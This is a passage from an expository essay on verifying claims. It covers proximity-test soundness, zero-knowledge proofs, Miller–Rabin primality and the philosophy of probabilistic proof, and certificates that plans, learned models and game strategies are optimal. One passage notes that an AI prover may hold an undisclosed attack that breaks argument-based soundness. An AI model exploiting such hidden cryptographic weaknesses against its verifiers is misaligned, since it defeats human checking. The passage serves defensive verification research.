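The number of entries the verifier must read to test the prover's table depends on what mathematicians can prove about these codes. Suppose the table is four times as long as necessary. Roughly speaking, proven results let the designer assume that each read exposes a bad table half the time, so reaching a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 128 reads. Under a stronger conjecture, each read would expose a bad table almost three quarters of the time, and about 64 reads would be enough. Fewer reads make the proof shorter, so some designers relied on the conjecture.

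In 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved several conjectures of this kind and proposed weaker ones to replace them. A designer who had relied on a disproved conjecture could no longer justify the stated soundness error and would have to add reads or find another argument, even though a counterexample doesn't by itself show how to forge a proof. Designers who had used the proven limits didn't need to change their systems.

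### Written proofs with a different kind of secrecy

The Fiat–Shamir transform gives up soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers long believed that any written zero-knowledge proof had to give up a similar guarantee. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* explains that Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved in 1994 that a completely non-interactive proof can't meet the original definition of zero knowledge.

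The definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator that can write an acceptable proof from the claim alone. If the simulator could also do this for false claims, the proof system would not be sound. If it could do this only for true claims, anyone could test whether a claim was true by running the simulator and checking its output, and would not need a prover.

Fiat–Shamir proofs avoid this problem only in the random oracle model, where the simulator can choose the oracle's answers. Nobody can choose the outputs of a real hash function, so a proof can be zero-knowledge in the model and still give its reader evidence to show other people.

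Rahul Ilango found another way around the 1994 result while a graduate student. According to Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography*, his proofs need no interaction and never let a prover convince anyone of a false claim. They have no simulator, but nobody can feasibly prove that they lack one from the standard axioms of mathematics.

To show that a map can be coloured with three colours, the prover proves that either the map has such a colouring or someone could efficiently find a contradiction in the axioms. A designated-verifier proof has the same either-or form. Mathematicians are confident that no such contradiction exists, so the reader can conclude that the map has a colouring. But if one did exist, the 1994 result would no longer apply and there could be a simulator. Ruling this out would take a proof far too long to write down.

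Quanta Magazine compares the result to an insecure lock that nobody can prove is insecure. Breaking the lock would prove it insecure, so no one can break it in practice. Similarly, a reader who could demonstrably extract the colouring would have shown that no simulator exists. The cryptographer Amit Sahai told the magazine that it was hard to think of a real situation in which this kind of secrecy would not be good enough.

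### When the hard problem is easier than it looked

Other arguments depend on problems that cryptographers believe are hard because many people have tried and failed to solve them. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

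Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged organisations to move to those standards at once. Its advisory told them to look for several older methods, including Ed25519's family of signatures and cryptography based on pairings, which are special functions on certain elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already recommended larger curves and would have led to a similar list without any new attack.

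On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation gave a more specific warning. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash is vulnerable to today's computers, but ordinary Ethereum wallets are safe. Those wallets also use a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if the foundation is right and its warning concerns the same weakness, that weakness does not affect every curve of that size.

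Tornado Cash uses pairing-based zero-knowledge arguments to show that each withdrawal matches an earlier deposit, without revealing which one. A cheater who could forge one could withdraw other people's money. Many pairing-based arguments rely on a number that nobody should know, hidden in the exponents of published values. Anyone who could find it could make commitments appear to contain whatever they liked, and so prove false claims. Solving the discrete logarithm problem would also let anyone compute the secret 7 from 13 in Schnorr's protocol, so a valid proof would no longer show that the prover was the secret's owner.

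A weakness in elliptic curves would not directly affect arguments based on hash trees, because those arguments don't use the curves, though nobody has proved that hash functions are secure either. The weakness would not affect the soundness of live sum-check or the protocol for telling two graphs apart.

Not every AI discovery in cryptography has such consequences. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers that Anthropic had published a few days earlier about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards. One presents a new quantum attack that would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Anthropic says the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this work.

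Hurst points out that for many schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem, but they don't know how hard that problem is. Verifiers usually judge its difficulty by the best published attack. This is a poor guide when the prover is an AI system that may have found a better attack, or that has access to one its developers are keeping secret. From such a prover, a live proof with unconditional soundness gives much stronger grounds for belief than an argument.

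Trust in a proof also depends on when it was made. A verifier that took part in a live exchange ten years ago needs to assume only that the prover could not break the scheme then. Someone who finds an undated written proof must consider whether a cheater could have produced it yesterday. A reliable timestamp would help if readers knew when the first attack became possible, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries.

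## Prime numbers certified by random tests, and whether this is mathematical knowledge

Much of the cryptography in the previous section needs large prime numbers. Computers usually find them with a random test that has a tiny chance of wrongly reporting a composite number as prime. Mathematicians will use these numbers for encryption, but they don't accept the test as a proof that a number is prime. Philosophers have argued since 1997 over whether they are right to refuse. The same question arises for interactive proofs, which also leave a small chance of error.

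### The Miller–Rabin test

A whole number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. The obvious test, trial division, tries dividing the number by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. For a number with 300 digits, that could take about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. Michael Rabin published a much faster random test in 1980, based on earlier work by Gary Miller. One trial on an odd number N runs as follows.

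1. Halve N − 1 until the result is odd. Call the result t and the number of halvings s.
2. Pick a random number a from 1 to N − 1.
3. Find the remainder when a^t is divided by N. Keep squaring and taking remainders until there are s remainders in all.
4. N passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any of them is N − 1. Otherwise N is composite.

If N fails the test, lecture notes from MIT (2025) call the number a used in it a witness for the compositeness of N. It is a witness in the usual sense, because anyone can repeat the calculation. A prime N always passes. By Fermat's little theorem, squaring the last remainder would give 1, and modulo a prime only 1 and N − 1 have squares equal to 1. The remainders must therefore either start at 1 or reach N − 1.

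For N = 91, halving N − 1 once gives t = 45. Dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, so 2 is a witness and 91 is certainly composite, although the calculation doesn't show that 91 is 7 × 13. But 9⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 1, so 91 passes if the tester picks 9. It passes for 18 of the 90 possible choices.

Rabin and Louis Monier independently proved that an odd composite number passes the test for at most a quarter of the choices. It therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 4⁻²⁰, less than one in 10¹². The test needs no prover, because the verifier can look for witnesses without help.

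### What a pass does to a sceptic's belief

As with the graph protocol, one in 10¹² is the chance that a composite number passes the tests, which can be very different from the chance that a number that has passed is composite.

About one in 345 odd numbers near 10³⁰⁰ is prime, so 345,000 of them picked at random should include about 1,000 primes and 344,000 composites. If each number has one trial, all the primes pass, but up to a quarter of the composites, or 86,000, may pass too. In that worst case, only one in 87 of the numbers that pass is prime. The chance that a number is composite after it has passed all 20 of 20 trials is at most about one in 3.2 billion.

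By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4. A sceptic who initially gave the number a one-in-a-million chance of being prime should, after 20 passes, put the odds at 1.1 million to 1 or better in favour. Ten more passes multiply the odds by about another million. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, notes that the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of the sceptic's initial odds against primality.

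In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami confuses the probability that a composite number passes the test with the probability that a number that passes is composite. The first is below 4⁻ᵏ after k trials, and Hamami concludes that the second is too. For a single trial near 10³⁰⁰, a number that passes would then be prime at least three-quarters of the time, but it may be prime only one time in 87. The mistake hardly affects Hamami's main argument, because more trials make both probabilities arbitrarily small.

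### Whether written proofs are more reliable

A proof can give its reader high confidence that a claim is true, a way to convince others, and an understanding of why it is true. People who argue about random tests often confuse these three things.

The philosopher Don Fallis began the dispute by asking what deductive proofs offer that random tests lack. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) considers several goals related to gaining knowledge and avoiding error, and finds none that satisfactorily explains why mathematicians reject the tests. Most of his arguments concern confidence. Trial division is a deductive proof, because a number that survives it must be prime if there were no mistakes. But people and computers make mistakes, and Fallis argues that trial division offers more chances for them because it takes far more calculations than the random test. The random test adds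 a risk of bad luck, but extra trials can make that risk as small as necessary.

Counting calculations exaggerates the difference. Suppose a computer gets one division in 10¹⁵ wrong, at random. It will mistake the product of two primes for a prime only if it gets the division by the smaller one wrong, so the risk is one in 10¹⁵ however many divisions it makes. The risk of bad luck in 20 random trials can be higher than that, but with 25 trials it is lower, and further trials reduce it. Fallis's conclusion therefore holds, but mainly because extra trials take little computation.

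Length matters more when each step of a proof depends on earlier ones. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, see a paradox here, because proofs are models of certainty, yet longer proofs are more likely to contain an error.

The accepted proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, fills about 10,000 pages, and no one person has been able to follow all of it. Easwaran grants that it almost certainly contains invalid steps. Someone who doubts a random test can run more trials, but rechecking a proof does not always help. Fallis points out that mathematicians took 11 years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. In another case, two groups of topologists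 announced contradictory results, and nobody could find a mistake in either proof.

Hamami (2020) calls this the reliability argument in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*. In a mailing-list post, *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results confirmed this way.

The comparison is a little unfair to written proofs, because a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a mistake. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* (D'Alessandro 2023) describes several proofs that were wrong as written but that experts could repair with existing methods. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements, but others corrected them using Perelman's own techniques. Mathematicians long thought that Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve divides the plane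 into an inside and an outside was hopeless, but many now consider its flaws modest. D'Alessandro thinks that published results are rarely false outright. The 37 per cent figure is the chance that a proof is flawless. The chance that its theorem is true may be much higher, though few long proofs could justify odds of billions to one.

### Whether high confidence is knowledge

Hamami accepts that a random test can justify believing that a number is prime, but argues that it cannot give knowledge. If a tester knew from 20 passes that N was prime, they could deduce that no number below N was a witness, including the numbers the test had never tried.

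Hamami compares this to drawing balls from an urn that contains either only white balls or more than three-quarters black ones. Someone who draws 20 white balls, putting each one back, can be extremely confident that the next will not be black. But most philosophers who study knowledge would say that this person doesn't know that, just as the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose. If they are right, the tester doesn't know that N is prime, only that it very probably is.

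Easwaran had already pointed out a difference from a lottery. A composite number would almost certainly fail the test, whereas the ticket holder's evidence is the same whether the ticket wins or loses. Hamami agrees that this puts the tester in a better position, but replies that the advantage doesn't extend to the untried numbers, because if one of them were a witness, the tester would still believe it wasn't.

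Hamami also argues that the tester has evidence against the result, because anyone who understands the test knows that it will sometimes mislead. But this argument would also count against written proofs, since mathematicians know that some accepted proofs are wrong. Hamami also suggests using the philosopher Martin Smith's view that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's being false would call for an explanation. This separates random tests from written proofs better, because an error in a written proof means that somebody overlooked something, which calls for an explanation, while an unlucky run of random choices does not.

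Even if Hamami is right, the argument is no reason to be less confident that N is prime. It also does not address whether the tester can convince anyone else.

### Passing confidence on

Easwaran looks for a difference between proofs and random tests in what a proof does for a community. Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. When all published proofs are transferable, any expert can check the evidence, and nobody needs special authority. A mathematician working alone would have no use for this property.

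Suppose an author wrongly claims that 91 is prime and publishes trials with 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. The number 91 passes all six, and a reader who checks the calculations will find no mistake. If the author had picked the six numbers at random, 91 would pass every trial about once in 15,625 attempts, but the reader has only the author's word that the choice was random.

Requiring everyone to use the same list of trials would stop authors from picking trials that a particular composite passes, but they could still look for a composite that passes every trial on the list. *Testing for primes less than a quintillion* (Cook, 2019) gives the example of 3,825,123,056,546,413,051, which is the product of three primes but passes trials with each of the first nine primes, from 2 to 23. An author who needed any one prime from a large set could search for a composite like this and present it as prime.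 Computing 64 trials from a hash of the number, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, would make that search hopeless in practice, but readers would have to trust the hash function.

For smaller numbers, the same nine trials are a deductive proof, because mathematicians have shown that no smaller composite passes them all. PrimePages' *Miller's test* describes a similar proof for numbers of any size. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, a number n is prime whenever it passes for every a between 1 and 2(log n)², where log is the natural logarithm. A machine-checked proof released in November 2026 settled the version this method needs, which concerns Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For a 300-digit number, the method takes about 950,000 trials instead of 20,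 and readers have to trust the proof of the hypothesis instead of someone's random choices. The random test needs only Rabin's much shorter proof that a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices.

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies to Easwaran that readers don't need the author's random numbers, because which numbers the author picked is a matter of history, not mathematics. An author can state that 2^6972593 − 1 is prime and invite readers to run as many Miller–Rabin trials as they need to be convinced. Readers of ordinary proofs also fill in steps in different ways. To check that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader may cross-multiply and compare 39 with 40, while another compares decimals. Jackson argues that requiring every reader to follow identical steps would rule out many ordinary proofs, and that forbidding readers to run their own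 trials would assume from the start that deduction is better.

Easwaran had anticipated part of this reply. A reader who repeats the test gets new evidence instead of the author's argument, as a scientist does by repeating an experiment. The difference hardly matters for a reader with a computer, who can become as confident as the author without trusting the author. It matters more in another of Fallis's examples, in which a mathematician mixes strands of DNA to test whether a graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly once. If no strand encodes such a path, the graph probably has none, but a reader without a laboratory has to trust the report.

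In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis conceded that the earlier papers had considered only what proofs do for individuals. Fallis agreed that shared goals are important, but argued that the goals transferability serves still don't explain a complete rejection of random tests. This seems right for tests that anyone can repeat, since a preference for transferable proofs is no reason to ignore a test when no proof is available.

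D'Alessandro raises a different problem for Easwaran by arguing that many accepted proofs are not transferable either. If a proof contains a serious mistake, an expert reader has to find and repair the mistake before the steps can justify the conclusion. Referees often don't check every step. In one survey, journal editors rated it more important for referees to judge a paper's novelty than to check its correctness. Riehl quotes Peter Scholze, who had doubts about one of his own proofs and said that every study group he knew of had stopped before reaching it.

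D'Alessandro therefore divides transferability into two requirements. Readers must be able to check each step, and the proof must be correct in outline, with any mistakes being ones that experts could repair. A published list of random trials still isn't transferable, because no reader can check that the choices were random. This account keeps Easwaran's main point but drops the idea that an accepted proof is always convincing as it stands.

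### Interactive proofs as a harder case

Jackson's reply works because anyone can run Miller–Rabin alone. To repeat the colouring protocol, a reader would need the prover's help.

Bledin (2007), in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, illustrates interactive zero-knowledge proofs with a cat who claims that a path joins the north and south gates of a maze. In each round, the cat puts a mouse down at a random spot, the mouse picks a gate at random, and the cat leads it there. If no path joins the gates, the cat can reach at most one of them from any spot, so the cat fails at least half the time. After 20 successful rounds, the mouse has strong evidence that the path exists. Beyond that, it has learned only 20 walks between random spots and the gates, which it could have explored by itself.

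Bledin's *Challenging epistemology* (2008) concludes that such exchanges are not mathematical proofs. It also considers what they might teach philosophers about mathematical knowledge, for example that philosophers need to account for interaction and probabilistic evidence, or that a proof is simply whatever persuades. Bledin finds all such lessons either old or misleading.

The Miller–Rabin test raised the same question about probabilistic evidence several years before interactive proofs appeared, so calling it "old" is fair. Interaction has precedents too. The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) compares transferability with the idea that a written proof has a "built-in opponent", whose objections it answers in advance. Defining a proof as whatever persuades is misleading by Easwaran's standard, because the mouse has excellent evidence but can't pass it on. The exchange also fails D'Alessandro's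 weaker standard, because an outsider can't check that the mouse chose its gates at random.

Fallis's arguments about reliability support the opposite conclusion. They give the mouse no reason to reject its evidence, and after 40 rounds the chance of error would be lower than for many written proofs. But Jackson's reply doesn't help the mouse convince anyone else, because a second mouse would need the cat to play again.

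Bledin's dismissal seems too quick in one respect. A list of primality trials doesn't convince others, because its author might have rigged it, but they can run the test themselves. With a zero-knowledge proof, an honest verifier's record is no evidence to anyone else, because a simulator could have produced an equally convincing one. The mouse's confidence is justified, but the mouse provably cannot pass it on by showing others the record. The older example of primality testing does not illustrate this limit.

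### Understanding

Fallis considers whether mathematicians reject random tests because they want to understand why a claim is true. Miller–Rabin gives little idea of why a number is prime, but the same is true of trial division, which mathematicians accept. They value understanding but don't require it, so the wish to understand can't explain why they accept trial division and reject Miller–Rabin.

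Clarke-Doane, in *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics*, calls a proof Platonic if it shows why a claim must be true, and Aristotelian if a computer could check it without using the meanings of the symbols. An Aristotelian proof is easy to pass on even if it isn't Platonic. This is also why a proof-checker can be useful when nobody understands how an AI system found a proof. Duede and Davey argue that using such a system with a proof-checker can still give people mathematical knowledge that doesn't rest on experiment.

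Two proofs that 32,767, or 2¹⁵ − 1, is composite show the difference between convincing and explaining. In a Miller–Rabin trial with a = 2, the only remainder is 8, so the number is composite. This is a short deductive proof that anyone can check, but it doesn't help with other numbers. The other proof uses 15 = 3 × 5 to write 2¹⁵ as 8⁵. Since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so does every power of 8, and therefore 7 divides 2¹⁵ − 1. The same reasoning shows that 2ⁿ − 1 is composite whenever n is, so a reader who understands it can rule out infinitely many other numbers as primes without testing them.

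## Certifying that a plan or strategy is the best available

One witness is enough to prove that a number is composite, but advice is harder to certify. Anyone can check that a recommended route takes six hours by adding up the times. To show that no other route is faster, the adviser must rule out every alternative, and there may be far too many to list.

### When a short certificate exists

A workshop makes x tonnes of one product, which earns 3 per tonne, and y tonnes of another, which earns 2 per tonne. Its labour limit is x + y ≤ 4, its steel limit is x + 3y ≤ 6 and its sales limit is x ≤ 3. Neither amount can be negative. An adviser recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which earns 11.

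Two of the limits show that none of the infinitely many other plans is better. Doubling the labour limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the sales limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the workshop's profit, so no plan can earn more than 11.

The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 for labour, 0 for steel and 1 for sales. Problems like this, with a linear payoff and linear limits, are called linear programs. By a theorem called strong duality, every linear program that has a best plan also has a set of multipliers that proves the plan is best. To check the proof, the reader only has to multiply and add, and doesn't need to know how the adviser found the plan.

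These multipliers also give part of the reason. Steel has the multiplier 0, so the workshop would gain nothing from extra steel alone. If the labour limit rose to 5, the same sum would show that no plan could earn more than 13, but the steel limit would keep the profit at 11. Proving the limit of 11 takes different multipliers, 2/3 for steel and 7/3 for sales.

Linear multipliers may not be enough when the choices must be whole numbers. In a graph of four vertices with an edge between every pair, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge has three members, because any two vertices left out would have an untouched edge between them. If each chosen vertex has the value 1 and each other vertex has the value 0, the two ends of every edge must add up to at least 1. Adding all six conditions counts each vertex three times, which proves only that the total is at least 2. No multipliers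 can prove a higher bound, because giving every vertex the value ½ meets all the conditions with a total of exactly 2.

A proof that three vertices are necessary has to use the fact that the values are whole numbers. The conditions for the edges of any triangle imply that the values of its three vertices add up to at least 1½, which rounds up to 2. Adding the rounded conditions for all four triangles shows that the total is at least 8/3, which rounds up to 3. Adding and rounding can eventually settle any problem of this kind, but for some families of problems the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

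### Why hard problems have no guaranteed certificate

Other kinds of proof might be shorter, but there is a general reason to doubt that a short one always exists. The class coNP contains claims that no NP witness exists, such as the claim that a formula has no solution. Any formula can be turned into a choice where doing nothing scores 1, naming a solution scores 2 and naming anything else scores 0. Doing nothing is the best plan exactly when the formula has no solution. If there were always a short proof that the best plan is best, there would also be a short proof for every formula without a solution, and NP would equal coNP. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

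Particular problems can still have manageable proofs. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a round trip that takes 178 days. A proof shows that no other tour is shorter, given a table of 3.36 billion walking times between the bars. Keld Helsgaun's search program had found tours of this length in three independent runs by 14 December, but proving that no shorter tour exists took another two months, according to the university's *Slice of Jeju*.

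The proof used a method called branch and bound, in which a program splits the possible tours into groups, calculates a lower bound on the tour lengths in each group, and discards any group that cannot contain a better tour. To check the run, the team started the search with a limit one second longer than the best known tour, so the program had to find a best tour again.

Someone who doesn't trust the search program needs a proof they can check. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce one for planning problems, where the task is to find the best sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The researchers modified A*, a standard search algorithm, to write out a proof as it runs, with modest extra computation. An independent checker can then confirm that no better plan exists.

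Interaction removes the need for a short certificate. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that every claim in the polynomial hierarchy has an interactive proof, including claims that a plan is the best. The prover shows a plan and its payoff, then uses sum-check to prove that the number of better plans is zero. The exchange takes many rounds, and if a fixed number were enough for every claim in coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Afterwards the verifier has only the values of polynomials at random points, and nothing like the workshop's multipliers.

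### Certificates that a plan is nearly the best

Suppose a city wants to put cameras at as few junctions as possible, with a camera on at least one end of every street. An adviser lists 500 streets, no two of which share a junction, and puts cameras at both ends of each. If every other street meets one of these 1,000 junctions, the plan works. Any plan needs a separate camera for each of the 500 streets, so the adviser's plan uses at most twice as many cameras as necessary. Li and Hai (2026), in *CASP*, note that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 for this problem if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption in complexity theory, is true.

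Even rough certificates cannot always be short unless NP equals coNP. Håstad's result on conditions with three terms shows that a computer can convert formulas so that those with a solution still have one, while for those without, the best setting satisfies only slightly more than seven eighths of the conditions. If short certificates could always rule out a perfect setting for the converted formulas without a solution, they would also prove that the original formulas had no solution.

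An adviser can also help by pointing out what to ignore. Li and Hai trained predictors to suggest which parts of a problem a solver could safely discard. A checking program accepts a suggestion only if the program can verify the evidence for it. When the test problems differed from the training problems, following the suggestions without checking lost up to 26 per cent of the best possible value. Checking the same suggestions first prevented any loss of value, so a bad suggestion only wasted time.

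### Options with unknown payoffs

In these examples, the verifier can calculate what a plan is worth, but sometimes the only way to find out is to try it. Suppose there are 100 million options with payoffs between 0 and 1, and an adviser claims that the best one pays 0.5. The verifier can confirm that payoff with one trial. But some other option might pay 1, and a dishonest adviser could behave as if it didn't. If the verifier tried a million other options at random, it would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding the better one. To be almost certain of finding it, the verifier would have to try nearly all of them.

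Christ, Reichman and Shafer (2025), in *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games*, avoid this problem by changing the claim to one about smooth strategies. A strategy that chooses at random is σ-smooth if it gives no option a probability above σ. When σ is 0.0001, the strategy must spread its choices over at least 10,000 options. One hidden option can then add at most 0.0001 to the average payoff of any such strategy, so missing it hardly matters.

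This helps because random trials can then check the adviser's claims. Suppose the adviser states the payoff of every option and recommends the smooth strategy that looks best. If another smooth strategy is better by 0.1, the adviser must have misstated at least 1,000 payoffs. That is one option in 100,000, so 300,000 random trials would find a false figure about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that one trial reveals an option's payoff exactly. If payoffs vary, it takes more trials to distinguish a small misstatement from chance.

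In a game, a player's payoff also depends on what the others do. If two players each have 100 million options, there are 10¹⁶ possible combinations, and each query reveals the payoffs for one of them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) defines versions in which nobody can gain by switching to a smooth strategy. The strong version, which Christ and colleagues' protocol checks, also requires the players' own strategies to be smooth.

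In a talk on the same protocols, Shafer (2025) says that with k players who have n options each, the verifier needs about knσ/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the most a player could still gain by switching. With n = 10⁸, σ = 10⁻⁴, ε = 0.1 and k = 2, that is about 2 million queries. Without a prover, the verifier would need on the order of n, or 100 million, and this number would also grow exponentially with the number of players. The logarithmic factors could cancel much of this fifty-fold saving, but the saving grows with n if σ is 1/√n, as it is here. Christ and colleagues also prove that no protocol could use many fewer queries.

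Smooth strategies suit problems where many options are about equally good, but they are useless for opening a safe with an eight-digit code. Only one of the 100 million codes works, so a smooth strategy with σ = 10⁻⁴ opens the safe at most once in 10,000 attempts, and a strategy that never opened it would still count as nearly the best.

### Checking a learned model against its whole class

Someone who buys a machine-learning model faces a similar problem. Suppose the model predicts yes or no, and its loss is the fraction of examples it gets wrong. About 740 random examples with known answers are enough to estimate the loss to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. But *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that a loss of 15 per cent could be excellent or very poor, depending on what other models in the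 same class achieve.

They proposed PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. The client draws its own random examples and questions the seller, then either accepts a model or rejects. Whatever the seller does, the client must have at most a δ chance of accepting a model whose loss exceeds the lowest in the class by more than ε. If the seller is honest, the client must accept a model within ε of the lowest loss with probability at least 1 − δ. The client benefits if this takes fewer examples than training its own model.

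The seller could use a protocol such as GKR to prove that it ran its training program correctly, but this would not be enough. The training data may have been poor, or the program may have settled on a bad model.

A simple class of models shows how the seller can prove that no other model in the class does much better. Each model predicts that a student will pass a course if the student's test score reaches some cutoff. Suppose that 10 per cent of all students score below 40 and pass, while another 10 per cent score above 60 and fail. A cutoff of 40 or more is wrong for all the low scorers who pass, and a lower cutoff is wrong for all the high scorers who fail, so every cutoff has a loss of at least 10 per cent. A model with a loss of 12 per cent is therefore within two percentage points of the best. The client can check the two percentages with a small sample, and can also see why no cutoff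 works well.

Now suppose there are d schools, each with its own cutoff. The seller supplies a pair of percentages for each school, and the client tests whether its examples fall into all these groups about as often as the seller says. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this takes roughly √d examples, while learning the cutoffs takes about d. For a million schools, that is about 1,000 examples instead of a million, ignoring other factors. The guarantee is looser than before, because the accepted model's loss may be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds a close general connection between PAC verification and testing whether data follow a stated distribution.

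In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) removed the factor of two for a more general class. They also proved that the client always needs at least about √d examples. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs its models can label in every possible way. Suppose d such inputs are equally common. Either each has a fixed label, in which case some model is always right, or a new coin toss decides the label every time, in which case every model is wrong half the time. The client can tell these cases apart only if it sees the same input twice. With a million inputs, it has an even chance of seeing a repeat after about 1,200 examples.

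The lower limit depends on the same input being able to have different labels. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each input always has the same label, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class. But in its protocol, the honest seller's work may no longer be feasible.

Mutreja and Shafer apply the method to choosing a portfolio. For example, a warehouse can stock 10,000 of a million products, and its manager wants to have whatever the next customer orders. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager needs about a million past orders to get within 0.1 of the best possible chance of having that product in stock when working alone, but about 10,000 with an untrusted adviser.

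For some classes of models, a client needs about as many examples to verify that a model is close to the best in its class as it would need to learn one. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a class in which every model outputs "no" on exactly half the inputs, and data where the correct answer is always "yes". The best model is the one whose "no" inputs occur least often.

Sometimes collecting examples takes little work but scoring a model's answers takes a lot. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a protocol in which the seller does most of the scoring. To detect an error of g in the claimed average score, the client still needs about 1/g² examples but scores only about 1/g examples itself. For g = 0.02, the client needs 2,500 examples and scores 50 of them, ignoring constant factors. A seller that shifts the average by 0.02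 must give a false score for at least one example in 50, so random checks soon expose it. The protocol verifies the model's average score but doesn't rule out that another model would do better.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) replaces the conversation between a model's seller and its user with a published certificate. Many training methods query the data many times, with each query depending on earlier answers. Reusing the same examples can make accidents of the sample look like real patterns, so the best methods for answering k such queries need about √k examples. The seller publishes the answers along with the model. Because the queries are then fixed, a user can check all the answers on one fresh sample, whose size grows only with log k. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14.

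Each user can check the certificate against their own data, so a hospital could test whether a model trained elsewhere suits its own patients. The user still has to repeat the training method's calculations, so this saves data but not computing time. The certificate shows only that the model is as good as one the same method could have produced from the user's data. If the method usually produces poor models, the certificate doesn't reveal that a better method exists.

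A client who only has to choose between two models can use two competing advisers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) assumes that at least one adviser is honest. When the advisers disagree about a fact, the client looks it up and trusts the one who was right. After looking up only one correct answer, the client can choose a model whose loss is very likely at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, even if both models are almost never wrong. With one adviser, they would have to look up nearly every answer. However, an honest adviser may need exponential time.

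### Equilibria in very large games

In poker or chess, a good strategy may depend on one precise move, so smoothness is a poor fit. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) uses the structure of the game instead. Its certificate contains the players' strategies and part of the tree of possible moves. Wherever that part stops before the game ends, the certificate gives upper and lower limits on the payoffs in the missing part.

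The verifier works out the most a player could get by changing strategy if every missing part of the game were worth its upper limit. It then subtracts the least the player could get from the recommended strategy if every missing part were worth its lower limit. If this difference is at most ε for every player, the strategies are within ε of an equilibrium in the full game. The check takes time proportional to the size of the certificate.

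Suppose two players take turns, nothing is hidden or left to chance, and one player's gain is the other's loss. To prove that a player can get at least a certain result, a certificate can give a strategy with one good move at each of that player's turns, but it must cover every possible reply by the opponent. If each turn offers 10 moves and the game lasts 12 turns, the full tree has a trillion endings, while the strategy reaches only a million. To prove that the player can't do better, the certificate also needs a strategy for the opponent, which reaches about a million more. In general, the certificate's size is around the square root of the number of endings, which is still far too large for long games.

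Hidden information can remove even this saving. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Zhang and Sandholm consider a many-round version in which only one player finds out what the other chose. When ε is small, any certificate has to include almost the whole tree. They also prove that closely approximating the size of the smallest certificate is infeasible in general unless P equals NP. Yet in experiments, they found very small exact certificates for several large games, including some with infinite trees.

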